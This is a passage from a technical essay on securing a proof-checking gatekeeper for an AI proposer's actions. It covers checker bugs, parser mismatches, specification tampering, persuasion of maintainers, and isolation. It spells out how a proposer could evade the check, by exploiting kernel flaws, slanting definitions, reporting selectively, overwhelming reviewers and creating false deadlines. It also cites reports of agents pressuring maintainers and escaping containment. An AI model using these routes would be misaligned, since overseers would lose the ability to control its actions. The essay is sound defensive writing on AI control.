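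According to the Lean project, the repair freezes an object whose counter overflows, so the runtime never frees it. This wastes some memory but can't corrupt any. The new `lake check --paranoid` command rechecks a project with several kernels, including a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. De Moura writes that this version stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the ordinary one might give a wrong answer.

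The flaw that Trail of Bits reported in September was in a Lean function that extracts part of a text, whose compiled code did not match its definition. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function should have returned an empty text by definition, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean lets a proof use the result of running compiled code, so an author could prove both that the extract was empty, using the definition, and that it was not, using the compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

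A proof that runs compiled code in this way has to declare an extra axiom, so Comparator would have rejected the proof under its usual list of three axioms. Banning the axiom doesn't fully solve the problem if the gatekeeper's own software is written in Lean, because a proof about that software's source code doesn't rule out such a disagreement.

The fourth defect was in the software beneath lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library. Lean (2026) describes a general-purpose AI converting zlib on its own and proving the code correct. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a test in April in which a Claude agent attacked the code after the theorems and documentation had been removed to hide that it was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and made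 nearly 106 million attempts.

They found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found one in the Lean runtime function that allocates space for arrays. The function added 24 bytes of overhead to the requested size. Sizes are stored in 64 bits, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes plus 24 wrapped round to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the caller then read a file of any length into that space. A 156-byte archive with a huge size in its header was enough to trigger the fault. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The function can avoid it by detecting the overflow before allocating memory, and a proposed fix was awaiting approval when the account was published.

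An independent checker and an inert file format, meaning one that holds only plain data, protect against different defects in this group.

| Defect | Independent checker | Inert file format |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed number | Stops it if the checker reads export files | Stops it, because the text can't hold the malformed object |
| Overflowing reference counter | Stops it if the checker doesn't use Lean's runtime | Probably doesn't, because plain data can still make the kernel create billions of references |
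| String function | Not enough alone, since a kernel accepts axioms that the file declares | Stops it only together with a check of permitted axioms |
| Buffer overflow in the runtime | Avoids it if the checker doesn't use Lean's runtime | Doesn't help if the reader trusts a length written in the file |

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 give some idea of how much the export format helps. They list six fixes for actual or possible soundness problems, four of which didn't affect Comparator users. The other two, including the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, were errors in how the kernel applied its rules. An export file still carries a proof that exploits such an error to the kernel intact.

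### Where testers have found bugs in verified software

Two older studies looked for bugs in verified software and recorded where the bugs were. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

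One of them was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof covering most of its work. The team traced wrong results from CompCert to its front end, the part that reads the C source, which the proof didn't cover at the time. CompCert also produced instructions containing a number too large for its field, because the formal description of the processor omitted the limit. In about six processor-years of testing, the team found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, but found them in the optimisation stages of all the other compilers.

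Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several machines that have to stay consistent with one another. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

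Several of these bugs would be familiar to anyone securing a gatekeeper. One let a client insert extra commands into a request because the code that packed messages didn't separate their fields properly. Another could make a verification tool approve an incorrect program.

The lean-zip test is a newer, smaller study with much the same outcome. Besides the runtime fault, it found that lean-zip's archive reader could run out of memory and crash because it used a size from the file's header without checking it against the size of the file. According to kirancodes.me, no theorem covered this reader. The later version of the theorem in Lean's slides gives the decompressor a maximum output size, which is a sensible limit to have in the interface itself.

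All three studies searched for faults that testing can reveal, such as crashes and conflicting results, so they can't show that the verified parts were perfect. The lean-zip result also comes from one program and less than a day of fuzzing. But the studies cover compilers, network services and compression, and in each of them the bugs were in unproved code, in the tools, or in an incorrect description of the software's environment. Builders who have proved a gatekeeper's kernel correct should expect to find most of its bugs in the file reader and the runtime.

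### Rules for reading a proposer's file

The file format should be simple enough that a short program can read it in one pass. Lean's export format comes fairly close. It consists of numbered records of fixed kinds, which refer to each other by number. If the program rejects any record that refers to anything but earlier records, no accepted file can contain a term that includes itself or points to something missing. The format must also not let a file change the grammar used to read it.

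The reader should validate the whole file before the kernel uses any of it. It has to confirm that every number is in range, all text is well formed, no name is repeated where it must be unique, and no data follows the point where the file should end. If any record is invalid, the gatekeeper should refuse the whole file. Repairing bad input requires guessing what the proposer meant, and the proposer can exploit the guess.

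Validation also means recalculating any value the checker can compute itself. Böving noted that Lean's kernel stores a short numerical code with each term and uses it when testing whether two terms are equal. A compiled file could attach a false code to a term, but a program that builds the term from an export file recalculates the code.

In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a similar failure in another kind of proof system. OpenVM produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. To save work, one of its libraries let the prover supply a value that helps to test a cryptographic equation, but didn't fully check that the value belonged to the required set. A dishonest prover could therefore make any equation of that type appear to hold. Their firm's AI auditing tool found the flaw, and OpenVM 1.6.0 fixed it. A checker can safely accept a hint from the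 prover if checking the hint is as strict as doing the work without it.

Size limits have to cover the work a file causes as well as its length. If each of 40 records joins two copies of the record before it, the file has only about 40 lines, but the last term written out in full has 2⁴⁰ parts, about a trillion. A short expression such as 2 to the power of 10¹² is just as bad, because the result takes 125 GB to store. The gatekeeper therefore needs limits on file size, nesting depth, the size of numbers, memory and time, and it must refuse any file that exceeds one. A memory limit of 8 GB would probably have blocked the exploit of bug 14838 before anyone knew about the bug.

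A program enforcing these limits has to compare the requested size with its limit before adding 24. If it adds 24 first, it will approve the request whose sum wraps round to 23.

Submitted code must never run in the checking process. According to Lean, Hulin's bug was only one of the ways such code can get a bad proof accepted. Keeping the code out is much more reliable than fixing these problems one at a time.

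Builders can use a verified parser as the reader. EverParse, which researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere published in 2019, takes a description of a binary format and generates a parser in C, with a machine-checked proof that the parser never reads outside its input and accepts exactly the files that fit the description. For security-critical formats, the proof also shows that each message has only one valid encoding. Microsoft uses parsers from EverParse to check network traffic in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. People still have to write the description correctly, and the proof doesn't cover what the kernel does with a correctly parsed record.

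Lean's current export format is text, based on JSON, so EverParse doesn't suit it well. The format may change to handle larger projects. De Moura reports one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of using external kernels can't cope with developments of that size. He wants binary export files and incremental checking, in which a kernel checks only what has changed. Moving to a binary format would be a good opportunity to generate the parser from a formal description. Incremental checking is riskier, because the stored record of what has already passed becomes part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who can edit that record can mark a theorem as checked without proving it.

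Most gatekeepers don't have this problem of scale. The tank's certificates, for example, are a few lines long and use a fixed library. The operators can check that library once with every available kernel, then store it where the proposer can't write to it.

### Executing exactly the action that passed the check

After the kernel accepts the proof, another program has to move the valve. If that program reads the request separately, it may read something different from what the gatekeeper checked.

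Suppose the request is a JSON file in which the field "opening" occurs twice, first with the value 0.3 and then with 1.0. The JSON standard advises against repeated names but doesn't specify how a program should handle them, so two parsers can comply with the standard and still return different values. If the gatekeeper's parser keeps the first value and the valve controller's parser keeps the last, the proof covers an opening of 0.3 but the valve opens fully.

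In 2013, the security firm Bluebox disclosed a flaw of this kind in Android. An Android app is a ZIP archive, which can contain two files with the same name. The code that verified the developer's signature checked one of them, while the code that installed the app used the other. An attacker could therefore add a program to a signed app without invalidating the signature. The fix rejected archives with duplicate file names.

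If the request stays in a folder that the proposer can write to, the proposer can also replace it after the gatekeeper reads it and before the controller does, so the two read different requests. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It can also occur within a single program that reads the same shared memory twice, so EverParse's Hyper-V parsers are also proved to read no byte more than once.

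The standard remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anything in a file changes. The gatekeeper copies the request once into memory that only it can write to. It builds the statement from that copy, checks the proof, and puts the hash of the copy into its approval. The controller calculates the hash of the bytes it is about to execute and refuses to run them if the hashes differ.

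The hash function has to be strong because the proposer chooses the requests. It could prepare a safe request and a dangerous one with the same hash, then submit the safe one for checking. For a good hash of *n* bits, finding such a pair takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, or 2¹²⁸ for the widely used SHA-256, which is far too many to be feasible. Older functions such as MD5 are much weaker. In 2008 researchers exploited MD5's weakness by getting a certificate authority to sign a harmless certificate, then transferring the signature to a forged one that could be used to issue trusted certificates for any website.

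Anyone can calculate a hash, so the approval also needs a signature or a secret code that only the gatekeeper can produce. The approval should cover the circumstances as well as the action. The approval for an opening of 0.3 assumed a pressure of at most 8.0 bar. If the proposer could reuse it later, when the pressure was 9.5 bar, the tank might reach 9.5 + 1.8 = 11.3 bar. Each approval should include the sensor reading, the version of the specification, an expiry time and a serial number that the controller accepts only once.

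A hash guarantees that both programs have the same bytes, but they can still interpret those bytes differently. The request with two openings has a single hash, so it would pass. Running the same version of one parser in both programs solves this. It is safer still for the gatekeeper to write out the action it has checked in its own format, and for the controller to accept nothing else. For the valve, this could be a whole number from 0 to 1,000 that gives the opening in thousandths. The gatekeeper would build the statement from the number 300 and send the controller that same number. The controller would never receive the proposer's file, and rounding could not make the valve's opening differ from the one in the proof.

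A gatekeeper that approves software usually can't rewrite it so simply, so the approval has to contain the hash of the program that will run, and the proof has to cover that program and not just its source code. If the program loads other files while running, the hash has to cover those too. Otherwise the proposer could get a harmless loader approved and supply the dangerous part later.

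## Protecting the specification and the people who maintain it

A gatekeeper with a perfect checker still releases dangerous actions if its specification permits them. The checker confirms that a certificate proves the statement it receives, but not that the statement matches what the engineers wanted. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread a common specification language, warns that a formal tool applies whatever property its user wrote, even if the user misunderstood it. So a proposer that finds no flaw in the kernel or the file reader can still succeed if somebody changes the specification.

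### How one changed definition makes an unsafe action provable

The gas tank's specification limits "pressure" to 10 bar and defines that word separately. Initially, it means the pressure at each moment. If the tank starts at 8.0 bar, a valve opening of *u* brings it to 8 + 6*u* bar after a minute. The largest opening that can be proved to stay within the limit is therefore one third, so the gatekeeper rejects an opening of 0.5.

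Suppose somebody redefines "pressure" as the average over the coming minute. A good reason to do this is that sensors are noisy, and averaging stops a brief false spike from shutting the valve. The pressure rises steadily, so its average is halfway between the first and last values, or 8 + 3*u*. For an opening of 0.5, the average is 9.5 bar. The proposer can now honestly prove that the "pressure" stays below 10 bar, and every correct checker will accept the proof, even though the tank still reaches 11 bar.

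| Meaning of "pressure" | Largest opening with a valid proof | Actual pressure after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at each moment | 1/3 | 10 bar |
| Average over the coming minute | 2/3 | 12 bar |
| Average over the ten minutes before each moment | 1 (fully open) | 14 bar |

The last row assumes the tank was steady at 8.0 bar for the previous ten minutes. After a minute with the valve fully open, the ten-minute average has risen only to 8.3 bar. The gatekeeper would allow a second minute, which takes the tank to 20 bar and the average to 9.2 bar, and would refuse only in the third.

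The main statement is worded identically in all three rows, so a reviewer who reads only that statement sees no change. Comparator's mechanical comparison of statements also misses the change, because the trusted challenge file uses the same altered definition.

A changed assumption can do the same damage. If the specification assumes that the pressure rises half as fast as it really does, an opening of 0.5 again has a valid proof. If two assumptions contradict each other, every action has a valid proof, because anything follows from a contradiction.

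All of this can happen without an attacker. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an "intent gap" between what people informally ask for and what a program precisely does, and argues that AI-generated code makes this old problem much larger. A proposer only has to widen the gap in its own favor.

### Persuading the people who decide

The proposer has a legitimate reason to contact the maintainers. It can report which requests the gatekeeper refused, and some of those refusals are mistakes. But if its training rewards accepted requests, it can earn the reward either by writing a better proof or by persuading the maintainers to loosen the specification.

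The checked system can mislead people about a proposed change to the specification without saying anything false. Suppose the tank's gatekeeper refused 200 requests last month, 40 because of sensor noise and 160 because the pressure really would have gone too high. An accurate report on the 40 could make averaging the sensor readings look overdue. Maintainers would have to ask for the full list of refusals to find out how averaging would affect the other 160.

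AI systems are also very good at arguing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on British policy issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point agreement scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

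The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. The AI systems wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

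These participants were online volunteers with no responsibility for the outcome, so maintainers should be harder to persuade. AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Most of the effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But a proposer needs a maintainer to agree only once, and the gatekeeper will keep using the new definition even if the maintainer later has doubts.

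An easy precaution is to ban open-ended conversation between the proposer and the maintainers. The proposer could file a short report with a fixed maximum number of claims, and the maintainers could check each claim against the plant's own logs. In the experiments, unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version made about 12, which are far easier to verify. This wouldn't remove the proposer's influence, since the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

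### Approving a faulty specification

Maintainers who resist every argument can still miss a fault in the text they are approving. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a given rule would guarantee that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how quantities change over time. Participants chose the correct answer from three options 45% of the time, while random guessing would get about a third right.

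When a rule allowed the robots to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. For a gatekeeper, this is the dangerous error, because it means approving a specification that permits a bad outcome. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference to accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored better on average but were as confident when wrong as when right. Most of the others were new to the notation, so practised maintainers would probably score above 45%, though their confidence would be a poor guide to whether they were right.

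In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues showed 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are short checkable statements about what a function returns. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Only 10% noticed the fault in the worst example.

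The incorrect assertions in this experiment rejected some right answers, but most of a gatekeeper's dangerous faults are in specifications that accept wrong ones. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described its function, which is closer to what a maintainer has to judge. For correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the number of bugs the assertions could detect.

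A maintainer who finds a formula hard to read might ask the proposer to explain it, but in the experiment, AI-written explanations brought no overall improvement. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required led to worse judgments than complete ones, and they made programmers more confident than having no explanation did. "This change filters out sensor noise" would be an incomplete explanation of this kind for the averaging definition.

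Relying on the proposer to draft definitions may also weaken the maintainers' knowledge over time. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worried about losing their understanding of the code they worked on. This doesn't show that they actually lost understanding, but somebody who hasn't written a definition in a year will probably find it harder to see what is wrong with one.

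### Too many changes and too little time

A proposer can get a bad change accepted by making enough attempts, even without a brilliant argument. Suppose a careful maintainer catches 95% of bad changes. If 50 bad changes arrive among the ordinary ones, the chance of catching them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The volume also makes each review worse. A maintainer with ten hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 20 requests but only three minutes on each of 200.

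Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how programmers handle faults that give no warning. Thirty-six programmers worked with an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The code passed the tests supplied with the task, and the instructions said these tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review would have caught the rest. In 79% of the missed cases, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

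Participants' alertness faded quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct piece of code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the pattern is real, even a short run of good changes makes a bad one easier to miss.

Ordinary companies already have trouble reviewing the volume of code that AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output of code changes with AI. Ten months later, they had nearly done so. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company didn't undo changes any more often, which suggests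 that quality held up. But people only undo a change when they notice a fault in it, and nobody at this company was trying to get a bad change through.

AI-written changes can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

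Deadlines make all of these problems worse. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when they were rushing. A proposer that plans the plant's work could create a deadline by scheduling a profitable job that the current specification forbids, then asking for the specification to be changed the day before the job.

### What happened to xz Utils

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines. The altered versions had already reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions.

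The person or group responsible, using the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years winning the trust of Lasse Collin, who maintained the package as an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan began sending useful patches in late 2021. In 2022 several accounts with almost no history complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project to somebody with more time. Many investigators suspect that these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin answered that his capacity was limited, partly for health reasons. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish releases.

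Most of Jia Tan's earlier work seems to have been harmless. The backdoor was in binary test files that nobody would normally read, and the code that activated it was only in the published release archives. Another change put a stray full stop into a small program that tests whether a computer supports a certain sandbox. The test then always failed, so the package left the sandbox out. Like the averaging definition, this change kept the check in place but changed its result.

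No gatekeeper's maintainer should be in Collin's position, where one tired person could give a stranger full control. The case is also a reason not to relax the review of contributors with a good record. Jia Tan needed years to build such a record, while an AI proposer that works with the maintainers every day could make thousands of good suggestions within months. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had pressured the maintainer of a real software project.

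### A procedure for changing the specification

The defence is to put every change through the same steps, however minor it looks and whoever suggested it. This includes any edit to a definition, an assumption, the plant model or the list of permitted axioms.

| Step | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes down the reason and lists the refused actions that the change should allow | Vague changes, and side effects that the reason doesn't explain | Writing time, and some small improvements that nobody bothers to propose |
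| Authors independent of the proposer draft the change | Slanted definitions and explanations | Slower work, without help from the system that may know the plant best |
| A program compares the actions that the old and new versions allow | Definitions whose effect nobody noticed | A comparison program that people must build and trust |
| The new version faces a stored set of known unsafe actions | The return of dangers that people already understand | Regular upkeep after every incident and near miss |
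| Two people approve the change separately | One maintainer who is deceived, bribed or exhausted | Twice the review time, and delay when either person is away |
| Everybody waits, for instance a week | Invented deadlines, and decisions made straight after a persuasive argument | A week of needless refusals under the old version |
| The approvers sign a record of the exact version | Substituted files, and disputes about who approved what | Keys that people have to protect |

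The comparison would help most in exposing the averaging definition. A solver can look for an action that the new version allows and the old one refuses. For a tank at 8.0 bar, it would find valve openings between one third and two thirds, such as 0.5. The approvers then have to decide whether the valve should open halfway when this takes the tank to 11 bar, which is much easier than judging a formula. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people example plans alongside a specification.

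The comparison program must have its own definition of everything it displays. If it takes its definition of "pressure" from the new specification, it will show the approvers that the tank reaches 9.5 bar, and they will see nothing wrong. The solver may not finish if the specification is complicated. The operators can then compare a large sample of actions, but a sample can miss a narrow range that the proposer intends to use.

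The stored tests catch the same change with less work. One test would be a valve opening of 0.5 at 8.0 bar, which every version must refuse. The proposer shouldn't be able to read the tests, or it could suggest a definition that refuses those actions and little else. The set also needs some safe actions that every version must allow, such as shutting the valve.

A second approver helps less than it seems. At the 49% detection rate in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, two people judging independently would both approve a faulty assertion about 26% of the time. For the example that only 10% got right, the figure rises to 81%. People tend to miss the same hard cases, as separately written checkers do. Giving the two approvers different work should reduce these shared misses. One could read the definitions while the other studies only the newly allowed actions, without seeing the argument for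 the change.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the decline in persuasion only after several months, so the effect of a week's wait is unknown. The wait more certainly helps by giving colleagues who never spoke to the proposer time to object. Urgent patches to the checker need a faster route, but changes to the specification rarely do. If an emergency reveals that the specification is too loose, operators can tighten it at once, provided a machine-checked proof shows that the new version allows nothing the old one refused. They should never skip the wait to loosen it. The exception for tightening works for the tank because a shut valve is safe. It would not suit a reactor's cooling pump, where refusing to act can cause an accident.

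The signature has to cover every definition the specification uses, as well as its main statement, and the gatekeeper should load only signed versions. As with signed releases of the checker, a valid signature shows who approved the file but not whether they were right to approve it.

Some open-source projects have adopted lighter rules for similar reasons. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), their policies generally allow AI help, but contributors must disclose it and a person must be accountable for the result. Disclosure also helps a gatekeeper's maintainers, because a human author may have used a copy of the proposer to write the draft.

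### Can people review specifications at the scale required?

The tank has one limit and a few definitions, but a specification for a power grid might have 50,000 lines and change by 2,000 lines a week. If careful reading goes at 100 lines an hour, two approvers would each need 20 hours a week just to read the changes. These rates are invented, but if approvers can't keep up, they will either approve changes they haven't understood or hold up the whole system. The experience of He and colleagues' company suggests that they are more likely to approve changes without comment.

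One reply is that people need to read only a short top-level specification. For the tank, it would be one sentence requiring that the pressure never exceed 10 bar. Anyone, even the proposer, could write the detailed rules beneath it, as long as a machine-checked proof shows that every action those rules allow satisfies the top-level sentence. The averaging rule would fail because it allows an opening of 0.5, which brings the tank to 11 bar.

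This works well where engineers can name the states to avoid. But people still need to review the plant model and the definitions behind the short sentence, which may make up most of the 50,000 lines. Some aims, such as not manipulating people, have no short formal statement. A short specification can also leave out important conditions. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), developers overtrusted AI-generated code when the requirements left conditions unstated. When every constraint and edge case was written out, they became more cautious than the code warranted. A top-level specification should therefore be short only if the property is simple enough to state briefly without omitting difficult cases.

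People can also ask for proofs of general properties that any sensible specification should have. For the tank, one property is that the gatekeeper never lets the valve open when the sensor reads above 10 bar. Another is that if it allows some opening, it also allows every smaller one. A third is that the assumptions don't contradict each other. A machine can check these proofs after every change to the specification without anyone reading the details.

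Of the two averaging definitions, the ten-minute average breaks the first property because it lets the valve stay open at 14 bar. The one-minute average satisfies all three properties, since a tank that starts above 10 bar has an average above 10 bar, and smaller openings always give smaller averages. General properties catch absurd specifications more reliably than subtly wrong ones, and people still have to think of the right properties.

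The remaining reply is to use AI reviewers that have no connection with the proposer. They can read 2,000 lines in minutes and don't get tired. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The weakest model found 32.5% of the flaws and the strongest 78.1%. These rates compare well with the human results above, although the tasks were very different.

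Combining the models helped less than it might have because they often missed the same flaws. Four of them each found about three in four of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed only one in 256, or about one flaw in the whole set. Instead, all eight missed the same 23. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A maintainer who investigated that explanation and found it mistaken might well approve the change.

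These were accidental flaws in program code. A specification is harder to review in one respect, because there may be no higher document to compare it with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test in which four AI reviewers, who weren't told what the code should do, looked for five planted bugs that required knowledge of the subject to find. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Five bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the results suggest that AI reviewers need to see the written reason and the top-level specification.

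The proposer may also try to persuade the AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that the way a change is described can bias an AI security review. The reviewers should therefore see the change and the independent authors' reason for it, but nothing the proposer wrote. The reviewers should also come from a different developer than the proposer, though models from different developers can still share training data and blind spots.

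The protection AI reviewers provide also depends on what they have the power to do. If they can only block a change or demand an explanation, a proposer who fools them leaves the maintainers no worse protected than they were without AI review, unless the maintainers check less carefully because an AI has already looked. If AI approval replaces human approval, the proposer needs to fool only the AI. But blocking alone doesn't reduce the human workload much, and a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) gave no support to the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so many changes.

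Operators who still can't keep up can limit how often the specification changes. They can review requests once a quarter and leave the old version in force until then. The proposer will lose some useful actions in the meantime, and a plant whose equipment changes every week may not be able to work this way. The people in charge of such a plant would have to accept a simpler, stricter specification or keep the AI system away from the controls.

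## Isolating the gatekeeper from the system it checks

The proposer should be able to submit a certificate and receive a verdict, but have no other way to affect the gatekeeper. Anything else the two share, such as memory, files or a network, could let the proposer bypass the proof check. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both reported that agents under test had escaped an environment meant to contain them.

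Isolation has three aims. The proposer must not be able to change the gatekeeper, since it could then choose its own verdicts. The proposer also must not learn the gatekeeper's secrets, such as the key that signs approvals or the stored set of unsafe test actions. Finally, it should not be able to stop the gatekeeper, although this does little harm if no actions are released while the gatekeeper is stopped and refusing them is safe.

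Isolation does not prevent a certificate from exploiting a flaw in the kernel, because the certificate arrives through the permitted channel, but it can limit the damage to one wrong verdict.

### From a separate process to a one-way link

The table runs from the weakest arrangement to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What the proposer and gatekeeper share | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
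| Separate process | Operating system, files, devices, processor, memory chips | The whole operating system, its permission settings, the hardware |
| Sandbox | The same, but the proposer's program can use less of it | The sandbox and its rules, the operating system, the hardware |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, processor, memory chips, often network and storage devices | The hypervisor and the hardware |
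| Separation kernel | A very small kernel, processor, memory chips | That kernel, the list of who may access what, the hardware |
| Separate computer | A network link, the building, the administrators | The software that reads incoming traffic, the administrators |
| One-way data link | A cable that carries data in one direction | The link's hardware, the software that reads incoming data, the people who install updates |

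An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory. This is weak protection against a hostile program, because the program can still make hundreds of kinds of request to an operating system with millions of lines of code. A sandbox reduces the kinds of request the program can make, but the program still runs on the same operating system. For Comparator's sandbox, Reservoir counts the operating system, the hardware and the sandboxing mechanism as trusted.

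A hypervisor divides one computer into several simulated ones, called virtual machines, each with its own operating system. If the proposer takes over the operating system in its own virtual machine, it still has to get past the hypervisor. Cloud companies rely on this to keep customers apart, and AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes limiting how far customers share critical resources as well. (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business.)

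AWS also offers enclaves, stripped-down virtual machines for sensitive work. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises treating an enclave as a single zone of trust, which means assuming that an attacker who takes over any component inside has compromised the whole enclave. A gatekeeper should therefore keep its signing key in a different virtual machine from the program that reads the proposer's files.

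John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981 for a minimal component that divides a computer into isolated compartments. It enforces the divisions and leaves other decisions, such as which compartments to create, to other software. That keeps it small enough for people to prove things about it.

If the proposer and gatekeeper run on separate computers, they don't share a processor or memory. The gatekeeper still needs software to read incoming data, but less can go wrong if the data arrives as fixed-size records over a simple cable than over a full network connection.

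A one-way data link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Certificates could reach the gatekeeper over one such link, and approvals could go to the valve controller over another. The proposer would get no direct reply, but if it reads the tank's pressure, it can soon tell whether the valve moved. The receiver can't request lost data, so the sender has to send everything more than once.

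A separate computer is cheap and easily fast enough for the tank, which needs one decision a minute. A gatekeeper that approves thousands of programs an hour may have to share machines with the proposer, especially if its builders want the checker close to the language model, as Ammann does at ARIA. In that case, a separation kernel or a verified hypervisor is the best choice.

### What seL4's proofs establish

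seL4, the small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, is the best-studied component of this kind. It has about 10,000 lines of verified code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists several layers of proof:

- **Functional correctness:** the C code does exactly what its specification describes and nothing more.
- **Binary correctness:** the machine code does what the C code does. Heiser (2026) explains that this matters because the compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and may interpret ambiguous C differently from the proof.
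- **Integrity:** one program can't change another's data without permission.
- **Availability:** one program can't interfere with another's access to resources.
- **Confidentiality:** one program can't learn another's information without permission.

The last three correspond closely to the three aims of isolating a gatekeeper, but they hold only if the designers set the system up properly. If the designers give the proposer's component write access to the gatekeeper's memory, seL4 will correctly allow it to write there. In some configurations, designers can list every permission in a file, and a verified program sets up the machine to match at boot.

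The proofs also vary between processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm is now complete. For 64-bit Intel-compatible processors, which most servers use, the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness but none of the security properties. The multicore version is unverified. The confidentiality proof therefore doesn't cover seL4 on an ordinary server.

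Even in a verified configuration, the proofs rest on assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that the hardware works as the mathematical model describes and that the processor's caches are managed correctly. They also assume that there are no errors in about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, which mostly handle entering and leaving the kernel, or in about 1,200 lines of boot code that run before the proved part takes over.

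The proofs also assume that no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory. Processors often have a unit that restricts such devices, but no verified configuration covers its use. A gatekeeper's machine should have as few of these devices as possible, and the proposer must not control any of them.

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program that can measure how long another takes may still learn something from the measurement. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the proof began, stated this limit when it presented the original theorem, which covered 8,830 lines of C on a single processor core.

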